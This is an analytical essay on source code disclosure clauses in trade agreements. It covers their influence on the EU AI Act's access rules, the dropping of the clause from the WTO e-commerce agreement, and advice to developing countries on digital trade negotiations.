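CCIA (2025) told the US government that most of its members typically earn over half their revenue abroad and so need strong, enforceable trade rules. In another comment, it called forced disclosure of source code, algorithms, weights and training data a threat to cross-border AI services, according to Reuters' *Warren accuses AI firms of trying to curb oversight in trade accord* (2026). The Telecoms Industry Association, which represents Apple and Amazon Web Services, asked American negotiators to resist efforts "by China and others" to mandate source code disclosure. BSA, a software industry group, wants the USMCA's digital trade rules left as they are.

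The fear of forced technology transfer is the oldest argument for the clauses. A firm that has to hand over its code to enter a market may later have to compete with a local company that uses it. Jones and colleagues reply that the governments that demanded code in this way haven't signed treaties with source code clauses, so the clauses restrain only countries that weren't the problem. This is a good point about the present, but treaties can gain members. Morosini and colleagues mention, in another context, that China applied to join the CPTPP in 2021. If it were admitted on the existing terms, the clause would bind the country that American firms complain about most. Defenders can also argue that a common rule makes it harder for other governments to start demanding code.

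Code can also leak from an honest regulator, because software is easy to copy and an official may later take a job with a competitor. Critics answer that trade secret law already covers leaks, and that a firm can enforce that law in court itself, whereas only its government can bring a case under a source code clause. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and the firm may have to sue in the courts of the country whose officials leaked the code. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing such rights abroad has well-known problems. A ban on asking for code avoids the risk, but it also stops regulators who would have kept the code safe.

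Defenders can also point out that most clauses let regulators see code when they have good reason to. This is largely true of the USMCA once an investigation has begun. But Jones and colleagues warn that without earlier access to the code, a breach may be discovered only after it has done harm. A regulator also needs some evidence to open an investigation, and may not be able to get it from outside the system. In a July 2026 letter to the US Trade Representative, reported by Reuters, the American senator Elizabeth Warren asked for an end to "source code secrecy provisions" and for regulators to have access to key information about AI models even without a formal investigation.

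Finally, regulators can test products and demand documents without seeing any code. This is probably the defenders' best argument, since it fits what auditors of large models need, but it depends on governments keeping access to that other evidence. A letter to the US Trade Representative, posted on Democratic Rep. Schakowsky's website, complains that the industry wants to stop governments from asking how weights work. An industry can't consistently tell regulators to rely on other evidence while asking trade negotiators to put weights and training data off limits.

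### What happened to the EU's AI Act

In the best-documented case, Irion used a freedom of information request to obtain internal European Commission documents. Luca Bertuzzi reported on them for the news site Euractiv in *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* (2023). The documents showed that the Commission's trade department had made several requests about the draft AI Act to the department responsible for digital policy. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission restricted access to source code for public authorities and outside auditors because of a digital trade agreement.

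The final Act lets authorities see source code only after tests and audits have proved insufficient. A lawyer expecting to defend the rule before a trade panel might well write it this way, because it helps show that each request is necessary. But concern for trade secrets could have led to similar wording, so the documents don't show how much of it is due to the trade commitments.

The case is still good evidence that a clause can influence a law without a formal dispute. Jones and colleagues go further and say that the EU "had to" reduce its ambitions. That is too strong if it means that a treaty left no alternative, since no panel had ruled on the question. The EU also kept access to code. A regulator with a serious doubt about a high-risk system can still get the code, though more slowly.

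Bertuzzi reports that the EU's draft enforcement rules of March 2026 would extend the Commission's powers, letting it inspect the hosting infrastructure of general-purpose models as well as their code and weights. The draft also sets independence criteria for the experts involved. The drafters evidently did not think that the EU's trade agreements ruled out such inspections. But EDRi (2025), a European network of digital rights groups, warns that the EU's digital trade agreements with Singapore and South Korea don't fully fit its own digital laws and could limit how it enforces or develops them.

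New Zealand reacted more strongly. The Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state, found that the CPTPP's source code clause did not adequately address Māori concerns about biased assumptions in the design and training data of algorithms. Jones and colleagues report that the government then stopped negotiating such clauses, including in its agreement with the United Kingdom. New Zealand is still bound by the CPTPP.

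No trade panel appears to have ruled on a source code clause. Irion and the Oxford brief both argue from the treaty texts and the WTO's record on other rules, and neither cites a ruling on such a clause. Until a panel rules, the practical effect of a clause depends largely on how cautiously a government's own lawyers read it. A large trading power like the EU can take a legal risk that might worry a small country with few trade lawyers.

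## The WTO agreement, bilateral deals and Maciel's advice to developing countries

Governments have no ruling to guide them on source code clauses, so they have the most control over a clause before they agree to it. The United States promoted such clauses for years, but in 2023 it stopped supporting one at the WTO.

### How the clause left the WTO talks

Seventy-one WTO members signed the statement that started the JSI in December 2017, and 76 announced formal negotiations in January 2019, with Australia, Japan and Singapore as conveners. In October 2023 the US Trade Representative withdrew American support for proposals on cross-border data flows, source code and data localisation (rules that make firms keep data on servers inside a country).

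The stated reason, according to Morosini and colleagues, was to keep enough "policy space" for domestic debates on these subjects. American officials increasingly thought they might have to regulate large technology firms to protect privacy, workers and competition. Katherine Tai, then the Trade Representative, said the real question was whether companies or the government should decide matters such as when a firm has to disclose source code.

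The conveners then dropped all three subjects, explaining that these "would require substantially more time", according to Digital Watch's *The WTO Joint Initiative on e-commerce*. The American decision was probably the immediate cause, but China and some developing countries already opposed the source code clause, and the conveners would have had to persuade them too. The Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which the conveners published on 26 July 2024, has no article on source code.

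Maciel doubts that the United States acted only to keep its freedom to regulate. In *The WTO Joint Initiative stabilised ‘Agreement on Electronic commerce’*, written before the American election of November 2024, she also connects the decision to the country's "aggressive industrial policy". She adds that Washington had come to treat important new technologies, and the data they depend on, as a matter of national security, citing executive orders on sensitive data and the controversy over TikTok. She notes that the United States had begun to seek wider security exceptions in digital trade agreements, as China had done for years.

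Her examples concern data more than source code, but the argument applies to code too. China took part in the JSI, so a source code clause there would have protected Chinese software, and an American agency that wanted to read a Chinese app's code would have needed an exception. The United States therefore had a reason to avoid the clause at the WTO even if it still wanted similar promises from smaller partners.

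Technology companies wanted the old policy back. Morosini and colleagues report that the companies' main business groups have urged Jamieson Greer, the Trade Representative in President Trump's second term, to restore American leadership in digital trade, protect data flows, and oppose data localisation and digital taxes, among other things. The administration has concentrated on digital taxes and on customs duties for electronic transmissions. The United States has not endorsed the Agreement on Electronic Commerce, and in 2024 it objected in particular to the text's security exception.

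### Maciel's view of the 2024 text

Maciel considered the text a useful baseline. It covers matters such as paperless customs procedures, consumer protection and spam, and she expected common rules on them to give businesses and consumers more certainty.

Maciel thought the WTO agreement was weak on development. By her count, the text uses "endeavour" 32 times and "encourage" 11 times. A government that promises to "endeavour" to do something promises only to try, so its partners would find it hard to prove a breach. She compared the text unfavourably with the WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, which deals with customs procedures. Under that agreement, a developing country can delay some obligations until it has the capacity to carry them out, and richer members have firmer duties to help.

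Côte d'Ivoire proposed this model in the e-commerce talks, and Indonesia and China added to the proposal. According to Morosini and colleagues, each developing country would have sorted its obligations into three groups: those that applied at once, those that applied after a transition period, and those that applied only after the country had received help. The third group was dropped during the negotiations.

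The official text, attached to the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), gives poorer countries some firm rights. A developing country can postpone any provision for up to five years and then for two more, and nobody can bring a dispute over that provision in the meantime. For the least-developed countries, the agreement rules out all disputes for seven years. The promises of help are much weaker, since richer parties "agree to facilitate" assistance on terms that both sides still have to settle. Once the extra time runs out, the obligation applies whether or not any help has arrived.

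Maciel called the removal of provisions on data flows, localisation and source code "not entirely negative". Developed countries were still reassessing how wide their exceptions should be, and she expected developing countries to need even longer to work out their interests. A less ambitious agreement might give them a "relatively safe and less daunting starting place". She argues that many governments weren't ready to decide on a source code clause, not that one would have been harmful.

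The closing articles support her view that the agreement is a fairly safe place to start. Article 35 allows further negotiations on "outstanding issues" from a November 2023 draft, so the source code clause could return. But the parties would have to adopt any amendment by consensus. An amendment that changed their rights and obligations would bind only those that accepted it, so a country that joins now could still refuse a source code clause later.

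### The agreement's status since Yaoundé

A treaty that binds only some WTO members can become part of the WTO's rules if all members agree by consensus to list it in Annex 4 of the organisation's founding agreement. Supporters of the Agreement on Electronic Commerce requested this listing in February 2025 and again in December. According to Digital Watch, Bangladesh, Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey opposed the request both times, and Pakistan joined them in December.

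The supporters tried again at the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. The conference ended without an overall declaration or agreement on its main priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). On 28 March the supporters announced they would put the agreement into effect among themselves while still trying to have it added to Annex 4.

Their declaration lists 40 participants, including China, Japan, the United Kingdom and the EU. The United States, India and Brazil are not among them, and the only Latin American participants are Argentina, Costa Rica and Peru. The WTO lists 67 members, apparently because it counts the EU and each of its 27 member states separately. In June, Chile said it would soon join, according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*.

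The agreement doesn't bind anyone yet, although some participants may already follow many of its rules under their own laws. It will take effect thirty days after the 45th acceptance. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, so if the EU ratifies, only 18 others have to. At the June meeting Singapore's ambassador called mid-2027 "an ambitious but feasible target". Some participants are still at an early stage. Switzerland opened a public consultation in October 2026 that runs until 28 January 2027, according to *WTO*, a post on Ziegler's international law blog (2026).

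It is not part of WTO law either. An interim annex uses the WTO's dispute procedure, but replaces the WTO body that normally oversees disputes with the parties' own committee and sends appeals to arbitration. In July 2026 the United States told the WTO's General Council, which runs the organisation between ministerial conferences, that the deal was "not a WTO agreement", according to the Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Pakistan objected to the participants' plan to use WTO staff and the director-general's office without the other members' consent, but not to the deal's contents.

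The argument continued in October, when the United States said that the director-general had no authority to receive the acceptances and the EU said that she did. The agreement was still blocked from Annex 4, according to the Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

The outcome of this dispute currently makes little difference for source code. A country bound only by existing WTO rules could join the agreement and still ask foreign firms for their code, as long as it gave their trade secrets the protection TRIPS requires.

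### The warning before the conference

Maciel had become more critical by the time of the conference. Just before it, von der Weid and colleagues warned developing countries against "deep and irreversible digital liberalisation" without measures to reduce inequalities between countries. Their article is mainly about the moratorium, a temporary promise by WTO members since 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as music downloads. The Agreement on Electronic Commerce turns this into a standing ban among its parties. Von der Weid and colleagues argue that governments would lose revenue and a tool of industrial policy, and that the ban might also cover AI services and cloud computing. They do not mention source code. Two of the three work for the Brazilian government, which opposes adding the agreement to Annex 4, but all three wrote in a personal capacity.

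A party can leave the agreement on 60 days' notice, so "irreversible" is too strong a description. The parties must also review the ban on customs duties in its fifth year, and they can still charge internal taxes on digital products. But leaving could be expensive in practice once companies and trading partners have come to rely on the rules. Morosini and colleagues make a similar point about Latin American countries already bound by trade agreements.

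The WTO-wide moratorium lapsed at Yaoundé because members couldn't agree to renew it. The United States and eighteen other members have since decided to keep an open-ended ban among themselves, according to Digital Watch.

### Where governments now write source code rules

In 2024 Maciel expected the subjects dropped from the JSI to move into digital economy agreements, trade agreements devoted to digital issues. She predicted a "patchwork" of rules that companies would have to check country by country.

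The wording varies a good deal. For example, the agreement between the United Kingdom and Ukraine gives regulators a wider exception than the 2026 agreement between India and the EU. Morosini and colleagues point out that the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a large Asian trade agreement that includes China, has no provision on source code.

Morosini and colleagues argue that Latin America mostly copies rules made elsewhere. Countries in the region have signed 53% of preferential trade agreements with provisions on e-commerce and data flows, but have not developed their own model. Chile, Mexico and Peru accepted the CPTPP's rules on joining and then used them as a template in other negotiations. Chile spread similar rules through agreements with Uruguay, Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay. Morosini and colleagues call this a potential trap, because the rules limit how a country can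 use technology and build up its digital industry. They suggest that governments gave up these options partly because they had few domestic digital companies to defend, and sometimes lacked the technical expertise to design their own policy.

The copying seems less complete for source code than for data flows. The Pacific Alliance, a bloc of Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru, has e-commerce rules much like those of the original trans-Pacific agreement, but no article on source code. Morosini and colleagues also note that most Latin American countries have no commitments on source code towards the United States or China. Mexico is an exception because of the USMCA. Countries without such commitments can still demand code from American and Chinese firms, which matter most in this market, without breaching a source code clause.

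Morosini and colleagues warn that the bilateral deals the United States negotiated in 2025, especially with countries in Asia and Latin America, threaten this freedom. They say these deals include provisions like the CPTPP's on data, source code and customs duties, but they don't compare the texts.

The deal with Malaysia, signed on 26 October 2025, bars the country from compelling American companies to transfer proprietary knowledge, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Unpublished source code is proprietary knowledge in the ordinary sense, so a demand for a copy would probably breach this rule. If the rule covers only transfers, an official could still read the code at the company's office. The CPTPP's ban on "access" is meant to prevent that. But proprietary knowledge includes much more than software, such as manufacturing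 methods.

Malaysia also belongs to the CPTPP, but that agreement's source code clause doesn't normally cover American firms. The new deal therefore gives them some of the protection they would have had under the original Trans-Pacific Partnership.

The commitments appear to run mostly in one direction. The US Trade Representative's fact sheet, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, lists digital commitments only from Malaysia, which promises, for example, not to impose digital services taxes or make American social media platforms pay into a domestic fund. By contrast, a CPTPP member that gives up the power to demand source code gets the same promise for its own software firms. Malaysia may have had other reasons to sign, such as access to the American market, but one-sided promises about technology do not help its programmers.

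The United States has also pressed its partners on customs duties. Jose and Kaukab (2025), in *Electronic Commerce and the World Trade Organization*, found that US deals with Cambodia, the EU, Japan, Malaysia and Switzerland all supported a permanent, unconditional moratorium on these duties.

### What Maciel and her co-authors advise

Morosini and colleagues advise countries with few digital trade commitments to ask whether the CPTPP model is worth following at all. They advise countries already bound by it, which may find leaving too difficult or costly, to use current and future negotiations to obtain binding provisions on development.

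Morosini and colleagues cite a study of 379 trade agreements that found only five with provisions on digital inclusion, such as help for people who lack internet access or digital skills. They recommend the agreement between the United Kingdom and New Zealand as a model because it requires the two countries to cooperate on inclusion and suggests ways to do so. They also want support for small businesses to be binding.

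Developing countries often ask for more time to carry out their obligations. Morosini and colleagues think they should focus less on this and more on identifying the technical help they need and making it compulsory. Extra time alone doesn't train anyone. Their advice is about digital trade in general, but for source code it could mean that a country accepts a clause only if its partner pays to train people who can audit software, since a regulator without such people would gain little from a right to inspect code.

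They also praise Nigeria's proposal in the JSI to let developing countries restrict data flows in whatever way they considered appropriate. The authors think this exception would have had the best chance of holding up in a dispute, because each government would judge its own needs. But they expect richer countries would have resisted it, partly because China might also have claimed to be a developing country. The same wording in a source code clause would probably meet even more resistance, since software firms want these clauses largely because of China.

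Von der Weid and colleagues recommend the Digital Trade Protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area, adopted in February 2024, as an alternative model. It forbids governments to make local data storage a condition of digital trade, but encourages them to develop data centres in their own countries. They like this combination because forced localisation can just raise costs where there is little infrastructure, while a country with no infrastructure of its own has little control over its data. They don't discuss how the protocol treats source code, so a negotiator who wanted a better source code clause would have to judge the protocol's wording separately.

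### The case for common rules

Governments had economic reasons for copying the CPTPP. Chile, Mexico and Peru hoped that joining it would increase their exports, attract foreign investment and give their firms a larger role in international supply chains. Its e-commerce chapter also offered a common legal framework. A software company that knows the rules in advance can sell in a new country with less legal advice and less risk. Jose and Kaukab report that supporters of the customs moratorium make a similar argument. These supporters say that ending it would discourage investment and raise costs, especially for small businesses and users in developing countries.

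Maciel accepts much of this. She wrote in 2024 that overlapping digital agreements were making compliance more complex and expensive, and she welcomed the Agreement on Electronic Commerce as a step towards harmonisation. She cited early OECD estimates that it could make global digital markets about 30% more open, but added that nobody yet knew how much of the gain would go to developing countries. Morosini and colleagues also recognise that countries may gain from joining the talks, because the rules that large economies adopt tend to become the standard even for those that stay out.

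But the benefits of common rules don't depend on a ban. If every country let its regulators see source code under the same conditions and safeguards, firms would also know what to expect. They would still risk leaks, and those that consider any disclosure too dangerous would prefer the CPTPP's rule. Either rule would probably be better than the present mixture of rules for a small exporter that mainly wants to avoid paying lawyers in ten countries.

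Maciel thinks broader agreement on such politically sensitive subjects may require talks between leaders in forums such as the G7 and G20. The G7 has no developing countries as members. The G20 includes Brazil, India and Indonesia, but most of the governments she advises belong to neither group.
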